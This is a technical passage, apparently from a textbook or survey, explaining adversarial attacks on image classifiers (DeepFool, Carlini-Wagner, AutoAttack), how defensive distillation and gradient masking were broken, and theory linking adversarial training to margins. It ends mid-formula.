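Most of SuperDeepFool's improvement over DeepFool comes from the direction of its perturbations. In a separate test on a wide residual network, shortening DeepFool's perturbations until they touched the boundary reduced their size from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool's perturbations had a size of 0.10 without shortening.

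The length of a minimum-norm perturbation is an estimate of the input margin, so these gaps are errors in measuring the margin, and they differ between networks. Adversarial training increased the median margin of ResNet-50 by a factor of 4.4 when measured with DeepFool, but by a factor of 8.9 when measured with SuperDeepFool. DeepFool can also overstate a difference. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch of an image's internal representation. The layers raised the median perturbation from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 with SuperDeepFool. A comparison of margins between two networks can therefore depend heavily on which attack is used, even if it is the same for both networks.

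SuperDeepFool doesn't always find the smallest perturbation. On the robust MNIST network, the ALMA attack reached a smaller median of 1.26, though it used 1,000 gradient computations to SuperDeepFool's 52. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues have convergence results for the DeepFool steps and the projection steps separately, but not for the combination, and they warn that a defence that obscures gradients can defeat the attack. The reported gains also come from their own measurements. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks for testing defences and included neither DeepFool nor SuperDeepFool.

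One of the seven, APGDmin, combines DeepFool's distance estimate with the steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For each image, it sets the initial budget with a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, using the dual norm of the gradient as DeepFool does. It then takes projected gradient steps, shrinking the budget towards the smallest successful perturbation after a success and expanding it after a failure. This turns a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack in a single run.

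Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to divide 12,000 forward and backward passes per image among the attacks in the pool. At each step, it added the run that improved the combined result most per pass. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it assigned 7,500 passes to APGDmin.

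## The Carlini-Wagner attack and the testing of defences

DeepFool does not use the original image after its first step, so it can reach the decision boundary far from the point nearest that image. The Carlini-Wagner attack, published in 2016, includes the distance from the original image in the quantity it minimizes throughout the search. It takes much longer than DeepFool but finds smaller perturbations. It also broke a defence that had stopped earlier attacks almost completely, which showed how easily a network can look robust when it is tested only against weak attacks.

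### The ℓ2 attack

Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner pick a target label $t$ and turn the condition on the label into a term of the objective:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The function $f$ is zero or negative exactly when the network assigns label $t$. The constant $c$ now multiplies the label term, whereas in the L-BFGS attack it multiplied the distance, so here a larger $c$ favours changing the label. For $f$ they use a difference of logits:

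$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa \Big)$$

The inner difference is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. With κ = 0, $f$ falls to zero when the target catches up and stays there, so after that only the distance matters. A function that slopes and then goes flat is called a hinge. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target leads by κ, which gives a more confident mistake and a larger perturbation.

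In the earlier example, $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ is the lead of class A over class B, and the point $(0.8, 0.2)$ has $f = 1.6$. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the attack minimizes $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \max(f, 0)$. The best direction is straight against the weights, and moving a distance $s$ that way lowers $f$ by $5s$. Until the boundary, the objective is

$$s^2 + c\,(1.6 - 5s)$$

which is smallest at $s = 2.5c$. With $c = 0.064$ the attack stops at $s = 0.16$, where $f = 0.8$ and the label is still A. With $c = 0.128$ it just reaches the boundary at $s = 0.32$. Any larger $c$ has the same minimum, because beyond the boundary the hinge is flat and the distance keeps growing. With κ = 0.4, the attack would go on to $f = -0.4$ at a distance of 0.4, provided that $c$ is at least 0.16.

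The Carlini-Wagner attack can find a shorter perturbation than DeepFool on the curved classifier $h(x) = x_1^2 + x_2$. From $(1, 1)$, DeepFool's perturbation had a length of 1.43. With $c$ at about 2.2, the Carlini-Wagner objective has its minimum at the nearest boundary point, $(0.313, -0.098)$, which is 1.30 away. At such a minimum the gradients of the objective's two terms cancel, so the perturbation must be parallel to the gradient of $f$ and meet the boundary at a right angle. DeepFool's perturbations did not meet the boundary at a right angle on residual networks.

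A deep network has no formula for the minimum, so the attack searches for it by gradient descent. The size of $c$ then matters even when it is large enough. In the two-input example with $c = 10$ and a step size of 0.1, the first step of plain gradient descent would cover 5 units, over 15 times the distance to the boundary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that values of $c$ below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but gave longer perturbations. They therefore use a binary search for the smallest $c$ that works, lowering $c$ after a success and raising it after a failure. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best one for any $c$, and in 98% it was within 30%.

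Gradient descent must also keep each pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping the pixels after each step can disturb optimizers that carry information from one step to the next, so the attack uses a new variable $w$ instead:

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of $w$ gives a valid pixel. For example, $w = 0$ gives 0.5 and $w = 2$ gives 0.98. With the logit hinge, using the new variable instead of clipping made little difference. For random targets on MNIST, the average perturbation was 3.47 with the new variable and 3.41 with clipping.

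The attack uses the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each variable using recent gradients. Adam found perturbations as good as those from plain gradient descent in far fewer steps. The attack restarts from several random points, no further from the original image than the best adversarial example so far, to reduce the risk of stopping in a poor local minimum. Finally, it rounds every pixel to one of the 256 levels of an image file. If rounding undoes a very small perturbation, a search that changes one pixel at a time repairs it.

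### Why the objective matters

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of $f$ on MNIST, with 20 values of $c$ per attack and 10,000 Adam steps for each value. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but for random targets its perturbations had an average length of 4.35, 25% longer than those of the logit hinge. Three functions of the softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases, though Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven.

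Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to how the gradient changes during the search. A fixed $c$ works only if the label term and the distance term stay in similar proportion. On a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. They report an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. $c$ must therefore be very large to move the image at all, and it averaged $10^6$ for an objective that uses the target's probability directly. Once the image has moved, the same $c$ makes the distance term negligible, and the search overshoots. The logit difference changes at a steadier rate, so one value of $c$ suits the whole path.

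Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it is only partly convincing in that case. It fits an untargeted attack, which raises the loss for the correct label $y$. The derivative of that loss with respect to $z_y$ is $p_y - 1$, which is almost zero when the network is confident in $y$. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for the target label $t$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $z_t$ is $p_t - 1$, which is close to −1 at the start because $p_t$ is close to 0, so the gradient isn't small. The vanishing gradient of the untargeted loss later became a central problem in testing defences.

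### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each run it finds the pixel whose change contributed least to lowering $f$, fixes that pixel at its original value and repeats the attack on the rest. It stops when the ℓ2 attack fails.

Gradient descent works poorly on the ℓ∞ norm because the norm's gradient involves only the pixel with the largest change. Descent shrinks that change while another grows, then reverses. The ℓ∞ attack instead penalizes every change that exceeds a threshold τ, in proportion to the excess. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues.

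The ℓ∞ version improved least on earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target for each image, its average change was 0.0092, larger than the 0.0078 for an iterative version of FGSM. For harder targets, it was slightly better than the iterative method and far more reliable than FGSM, which reached a random target on only 51% of the images.

### How far DeepFool overstated the margin

DeepFool is untargeted, so for a fair comparison Carlini and Wagner attacked every wrong label and kept the shortest perturbation. On ImageNet, they tried a random sample of 100 labels instead. They wrote their own version of DeepFool.

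| Data | Carlini-Wagner, mean ℓ2 | DeepFool, mean ℓ2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 2.8 |

The true average margin can't exceed the smaller Carlini-Wagner figure, so DeepFool overstated it by a factor of at least 1.6 on the MNIST network and at least 5 on the CIFAR-10 network. Because the factor varies so much, dividing DeepFool's estimates by a constant wouldn't correct them. The MNIST network's average margin is 2.5 times the CIFAR-10 network's by DeepFool's estimates, but 8 times by the Carlini-Wagner attack's.

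The Carlini-Wagner attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, although none took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker but generally too slow for adversarial training, which must attack every training image repeatedly.

### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had proposed defensive distillation as a way to protect any network by retraining it. The method divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

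$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. With $T = 100$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. The defender trains a network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and uses it at temperature 1 to classify new images. A label such as "80% seven, 20% one" contains more information than "seven". The hope was that this extra information would prevent overfitting and so remove adversarial examples.

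The first results looked excellent. Papernot's group tested the defence on MNIST with JSMA, its own ℓ0 attack, which changes a few pixels at a time. The attack's success rate fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$.

But the defence had mainly changed the scale of the logits. To fit its training labels at $T = 100$, the second network must produce logits about 100 times larger than usual, and at temperature 1 they are no longer divided by 100. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. If logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 200, 100 and 0, the probability of the first class differs from 1 by less than $10^{-43}$. In 32-bit arithmetic the gradient of the loss is then exactly zero, so L-BFGS, FGSM and DeepFool have no direction to follow. Rescaling the logits makes the network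 more confident but doesn't move the boundary, as with the two-input classifier whose weights grew tenfold.

JSMA failed for a related reason. It gives equal weight to changes in all the logits, including those of classes with no chance of being predicted, and larger logits make this worse. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) fixed this flaw by dividing the logits by $T$ and then using the gradient of the softmax output. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack's success rate against the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and it changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack also succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, although they had designed the modifications for the distilled one.

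The logit hinge needs no such repair, because it bypasses the softmax. If all the logits are 100 times larger, the binary search finds a $c$ 100 times smaller. The ℓ2 attack reached every target on the distilled networks. For random targets, distillation increased the average perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. This gave some protection, but far less than the 0.5% attack success rate had suggested. On MNIST, the temperature had almost no correlation with the average perturbation size (−0.05).

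Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They created adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on the distilled one. Raising κ made the examples transfer more often, and at κ = 40 all of them fooled the distilled network. FGSM still failed after they divided the distilled network's logits by $T$, and they couldn't explain why.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

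Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for the same fault in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were presented as withstanding white-box attacks, and none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially.

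Some of the defences included a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image before the network classifies it. Such a filter $g$ returns nearly the same image, $g(x) \approx x$, so the attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and treat it as the identity in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation.

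Other defences randomly transformed the image or the network, so each gradient reflected a single random draw. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation. A last group ran the image through a long optimization loop, which made gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can remove the loop from the calculation by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

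After these attacks, six of the seven defences had accuracies between 0% and 9%. The seventh, which was only partially broken, kept 55% on MNIST. The two defences that didn't mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, close to 8/255. Gradient attacks on it worked normally but succeeded less often. We would expect this if the training had moved the boundary away from the images, though failed attacks can't prove it.

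Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- FGSM does more damage than an iterative attack.
- Attacks without access to the weights do more damage than attacks with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

None of these signs should appear when a gradient attack works properly. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might be incomplete, but many researchers later treated a defence with none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that some defences mask gradients without showing these signs. They are particularly concerned with defences that add random noise to the network.

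A more demanding test is an adaptive attack, designed against one defence with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and Wagner had already asked for this in 2016, when they advised researchers to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence.

### AutoAttack

The results of adaptive attacks depend on the skill and effort of the person carrying them out. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks designed for anyone to run without tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

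| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradient steps within the budget |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | Gradient steps within the budget, towards nine target labels in turn |
| Targeted FAB | Shortest perturbation that reaches each of nine target labels |
| Square Attack | Random changes, using the network's scores but no gradients |

APGD, the version of PGD that sets its own step size, starts with steps of 2ε to explore the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

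The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss deals with the problem that defensive distillation had exposed. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits, the untargeted version is

$$\text{DLR loss} = -\,\frac{\text{logit margin}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator cancels the scale of the logits. If the first class is correct, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of −0.5, and so do logits of 200, 100 and 0. The Carlini-Wagner logit difference is a hundred times larger in the second case. Its gradient doesn't vanish as cross-entropy's does, but Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could still disrupt an attack that uses it.

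One CIFAR-10 defence shows how much an attack's loss function can matter. The network had a clean accuracy of 81.3%, and APGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.7%. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. APGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered the accuracy to 41.2%, and all four attacks together lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant was also enough to make PGD with cross-entropy effective.

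Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13. On the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of PGD. The ensemble needed a variety of attacks, because each one was weaker than the best single attack on at least one network. The largest gap in robust accuracy was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for APGD with the DLR loss.

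Croce and Hein themselves present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, so it doesn't replace adaptive attacks.

### How the attacks now rank

Several newer minimum-norm attacks find perturbations as short as those of the Carlini-Wagner attack with much less computation. DDN (decoupling direction and norm) removes the constant $c$. It takes a gradient step and then rescales the whole perturbation to a chosen length. If the image is now adversarial, the next length is slightly shorter; otherwise it is slightly longer. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends this to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is closer to DeepFool. It projects the image onto a linear approximation of the boundary but draws each step back towards the original image, and it keeps searching after it finds its first adversarial example.

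AttackBench, the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, includes all of these attacks. The table gives the ℓ2 optimality score, out of 100, for one implementation of each attack on each of the five CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarial training, unseen attacks | Masked gradients | Adversarial training, extra data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
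| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |
| Fast gradient method | 44.3 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

The separate scores show that DeepFool is clearly better than a single gradient step on the undefended network, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had claimed. Its average score is barely higher because it fails almost completely on the network with masked gradients.

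The Carlini-Wagner attack is still close to the best on the undefended network and on one of the adversarially trained ones, but it does much worse than the best attacks on the certified defence. The limit of 2,000 passes per image partly explains this. Most versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack take up to 10,000 steps for each value of $c$, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the search. Attacks that don't search over $c$ make better use of a small number of passes.

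The order is different in ℓ∞, where a targeted version of APGD led with 97.6, just ahead of ordinary APGD with 97.5. The Carlini-Wagner attack scored 62.5, about the same as FGSM, although it used over 30 times as many passes per image. APGD's lead is consistent with the 2026 selection by Scionis and colleagues, which gave a large share of passes to APGDmin.

The strength of an attack depends partly on its implementation. The ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack averages 81.8 in one software library and 64.8 in another, and FMN ranges from 53.9 to 90.8. A published margin or robust accuracy therefore depends on which implementation was used, as well as on the attack itself.

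An attack that ranks high overall can also perform poorly on a particular network. Without the masked-gradient network, FAB would average 94.0, close to DDN's 95.3. The masked-gradient network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes and its gradients give little information about the boundary. When Croce and Hein tested the same defence, FAB found no adversarial examples and left the accuracy at 79.3%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.4%.

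## Proofs that link adversarial training to margin

For a linear classifier, exact formulas give the distance to the decision boundary and the loss under the worst perturbation. Researchers have used these formulas to prove how adversarial training affects the margin. Their theorems for deep networks are much weaker.

### The exact adversarial loss of a linear classifier

Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the classifier give the score $w \cdot x + b$. The signed score $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the classifier is right. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation within the budget can lower it by at most $\varepsilon \|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. Logistic regression minimizes the softplus function, $\zeta(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$, of the negative signed score. Its loss under the worst perturbation is therefore

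$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \zeta\big(-y(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b)\big) = \zeta\big(\varepsilon \|w\|_* - y(w \cdot x + b)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this loss for ℓ∞ budgets, where the dual norm is $\|w\|_1$. Their printed formula multiplies the penalty by $y$, which gives it the wrong sign for examples labeled −1. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for any norm and a broad class of convex losses. Because the maximum has a formula, adversarial training of a linear classifier is an ordinary convex problem and needs no attack algorithm.

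The earlier classifier $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ has $\|w\|_1 = 7$, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of at most 0.1 can lower the signed score at $(0.8, 0.2)$ by up to 0.7, from 1.6 to 0.9. This raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.34.

The signed score of a correctly labeled example is also its input margin $d$ multiplied by $\|w\|_*$, so the adversarial loss equals

$$\zeta\big(-\|w\|_* (d - \varepsilon)\big)$$

Adversarial training thus treats every example as if it were ε closer to the boundary than it is. In the example, $7 \times (0.229 - 0.1) = 0.9$.

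### The contrast with weight decay

Weight decay is an older way to prevent overfitting. Its ℓ1 version adds $\lambda \|w\|_1$ to the loss, whereas the adversarial loss has $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ inside the softplus. The table compares the two at $(0.8, 0.2)$ when all the weights are multiplied by ten, which doesn't move the boundary.

| Weights | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss, ε = 0.1 | Adversarial loss, ε = 0.25 | Ordinary loss plus weight decay, λ = 0.1 |
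|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| (30, −40) | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 1.70 | 7.00 |

Weight decay penalizes larger weights wherever the example lies. Their effect on the adversarial loss depends on whether the example's input margin of 0.229 exceeds the budget ε. Larger weights reduce this loss almost to zero when ε = 0.1 but increase it when ε = 0.25.

Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a penalty that can disappear once the classifier has a good margin. The pull towards smaller weights is ε times the probability of the wrong label under attack. With ε = 0.1, that probability is 0.29 for the original weights and 0.0001 for the larger weights. They add that the penalty may not fade if the model underfits its training data, and that adversarial training then makes the underfitting worse.

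With several classes, ℓ1 weight decay also overestimates the damage an attacker can do, because it penalizes the weights of each class as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each one. A single perturbation can rarely do the most damage to all of them. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to learn but did not improve its accuracy on new digits.

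### Robust and regularized support vector machines

For support vector machines (SVMs), a penalty on the weights can be exactly equivalent to protection against an attacker. An SVM uses the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the signed score or zero, whichever is larger. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the following two problems have the same solutions:

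$$\min_{w,b} \; \max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c} \; \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b)\big)$$

$$\min_{w,b} \; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big)$$

The second replaces the first's attacker with a penalty. Moving an example by a distance $r$ raises its hinge loss by at most $r\|w\|_*$, so a total budget of $c$ can raise the summed loss by at most $c\|w\|_*$. The attacker reaches this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, whose loss is already on the sloping part of the hinge.

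The proof therefore requires that every choice of weights misclassify at least one example, so no linear classifier can separate the two classes. If one can, some of the perturbation may fall on the flat part of the hinge loss, where it doesn't increase the loss, and the penalty is only an upper bound on the total increase. The classes are often separable in kernel SVMs, which are linear in a transformed feature space. With the common Gaussian kernel, the training data are always separable in that space.

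The attacker in this theorem is also weaker than the one in adversarial training, because all the examples share the budget $c$ instead of each being moved by ε. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too pessimistic for noise-like disturbances, because they allow all the examples to move in the worst direction at once. With separate budgets and a hinge loss, the attack adds the full $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to the loss of each misclassified example and nothing to the loss of an example far enough on the correct side. The strength of the penalty then depends on how many examples are near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

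Xu and colleagues also used robustness to explain why SVMs generalize. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. They divide the input space into small cells and pair test examples with training examples that have the same label and lie in the same cell, at most a distance $c$ away. As both sets grow, the share of test examples with a partner approaches 1, so a classifier that withstands perturbations of size $c$ on the training set must do well on nearly all of the test set. However, the proof concerns only very large samples.

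### Which margin adversarial training maximizes

If a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, scaling up its weights brings the logistic loss ever closer to zero, so the loss has no minimum. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and their direction determines the boundary. A classifier's margin on a training set is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. Earlier work had shown that ordinary gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin, because the examples with the lowest signed scores dominate the loss as the weights grow. The error in the direction falls only as $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

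*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a single training point, $x = (1, 0)$ with $y = 1$. With no bias term, the largest possible margin is 1. Suppose training starts at $w = (0, 5)$ with a step size of 1. Ordinary gradient descent leaves the second weight at 5 and raises the first roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. A margin of 0.9 requires a first weight of 10.3, which takes about 30,000 steps. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.9 also shrinks the second weight, because the worst perturbation points directly against $w$. After seven steps the weights are about $(2.9, 1.3)$ and the margin is 0.92.

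The perceptron, an older learning algorithm that changes the weights only after a mistake, has a short proof of such a speed-up. In the adversarial version by Charles and colleagues, the weights start at zero and change whenever an example lies on the wrong side of the boundary or within ε of it. Let the inputs have length at most 1, and let ρ be the largest possible margin, with ε < ρ. Each change adds at least $\rho - \varepsilon$ to the component of $w$ along the best direction and at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2$ to its squared length. After $T$ changes,

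$$T(\rho - \varepsilon) \le \|w\|_2 \le \sqrt{T}\,(1 + \varepsilon), \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \le \left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\rho-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

When the changes stop, every example is at least ε from the boundary. For ρ = 1 and ε = 0.9, this happens after at most 361 changes.

For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues proved that adversarial gradient descent reaches a margin of ε in a number of steps that grows polynomially as ε approaches ρ. Ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many steps. Adversarial examples alone do not guarantee this faster rate. If each round of training picks an arbitrary classifier that fits the original data and all the adversarial examples so far, the margin can stay small for exponentially many rounds in the input dimension.

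Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that adversarial training under an ℓ2 attack converges to the same largest-ℓ2-margin classifier as ordinary training, provided ε is smaller than the margin ρ. The error in the classifier's direction can fall as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors, but only if the trainer fixes $T$ in advance and sets ε below ρ by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. If ε stays fixed as $T$ grows, the rate is $1/\log T$ with a smaller constant. Choosing ε to get the faster rate requires knowing ρ, which an SVM can compute directly, so the theorem is more useful for understanding adversarial training than as a faster way to find the classifier.

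Under attacks in other norms, the limit itself changes. Li and colleagues proved that training converges to the solution of

$$\max_{\|w\|_2 = 1} \; \min_i \; \big( y_i\, w \cdot x_i - \varepsilon \|w\|_* \big)$$

The limit of adversarial training is the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin after the attacker has moved every training example as harmfully as possible. As ε approaches the largest possible margin in the attacker's norm, this limit approaches the classifier that has that margin. The proven convergence rate for these norms is only logarithmic, no better than that of ordinary training.

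Two training points are enough to show the change. The point $(1, 0.5)$ has label 1, the point $(-1, -0.5)$ has label −1, and the attacker's perturbations are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Budget ε | Direction of the weights | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 1.12 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | (3, 1) | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 up to 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A larger budget widens the ℓ∞ margin but narrows the ℓ2 margin. When ε is at least 0.5, the classifier ignores the second input because the attacker can cancel whatever that input contributes. The theorem concerns only the margin on the training set. On new data, ignoring the second input may improve accuracy if that input is mostly noise, or reduce it if the input contains information that the first lacks.

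If ε exceeds the largest possible margin in the attacker's norm, no linear classifier can classify every training example correctly under all allowed perturbations. The adversarial loss then has a single finite minimum, and Li and colleagues proved that ordinary training with a suitable penalty on $\|w\|_*$ has the same solution. The penalty can therefore fade on all the training examples only if ε is smaller than that margin.

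### Linear regression, lasso and ridge

In linear regression the model predicts a number, so there is no boundary, but the dual norm appears in the same way. The worst perturbation increases the absolute error on each example by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, which gives the loss

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( |y_i - w \cdot x_i| + \varepsilon \|w\|_* \big)^2$$

Adversarial training of linear regression resembles lasso under an ℓ∞ attack and ridge regression under an ℓ2 attack. Lasso adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the squared error and sets many weights to zero, while ridge regression adds a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$ and shrinks the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted these models to data on 442 diabetes patients, and the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of lasso. They proved that the correspondence is exact when the outputs are positive, each input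 variable averages zero and the weights are small relative to the outputs. The correspondence is approximate when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

Older results also connect these penalties to an attacker, but they limit the attacker differently. As *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) explains, a variant of lasso solves a problem in which the attacker has a fixed budget for altering each column of the data table, where a column contains one input variable for all the examples. A variant of ridge regression solves the problem in which a single budget covers the whole table. Adversarial training instead gives each row, or example, its own budget.

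Adversarial training differs most from these methods when the perturbation budget ε is small. Suppose the training set is a single example with an input of norm 1 and a target of 1, and let $a$ be the model's prediction. Ridge regression minimizes $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a^2$, which gives $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$, so any positive penalty moves the prediction away from 1. An ℓ2 adversary changes the loss to $(|1-a| + \varepsilon|a|)^2$, which is minimized at $a = 1$ for every ε below 1 and at $a = 0$ for every ε above 1.

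Ribeiro and colleagues proved a general version for models with more weights than examples and linearly independent inputs. For perturbations up to a size that depends on the data, adversarial training produces the weights with the smallest $\|w\|_*$ among those that fit every output exactly. Similarly, the largest-margin classifier has the smallest $\|w\|_*$ among those that give every example a signed score of at least 1.

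An exact fit also reproduces the noise in the data, so the smallest budgets may not give the best predictions. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genes. With 1,000 genetic variables, both lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training with well-chosen settings clearly outperformed the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. With more variables, the three performed similarly. The researchers also proved that ℓ∞ adversarial training can match lasso's guaranteed accuracy with a budget chosen without knowing the noise level, whereas lasso's penalty must be set in proportion to it. For large enough training sets, this budget is above the threshold for an exact fit.

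### Margin bounds for deep networks

Deep networks have no formula for the worst perturbation like the one for linear models, and Li and colleagues say the lack of a proper definition of margin for neural networks is an obstacle to extending their results. Other theoretical work bounds a trained network's test error using its margins on the training set.

Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved a well-known bound of this kind in 2017, which Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, cites to justify training for larger logit margins. Let the $N$ training inputs have ℓ2 norms of at most $B$, and choose a threshold $\gamma > 0$. With probability at least $1 - \eta$ over the choice of training set,

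$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{share of training examples with logit margin} \le \gamma \;+\; \tilde{O}\left( \frac{B R}{\gamma \sqrt{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}} \right)$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. For a network with $D$ layers and ordinary piecewise linear units, the complexity $R$ is

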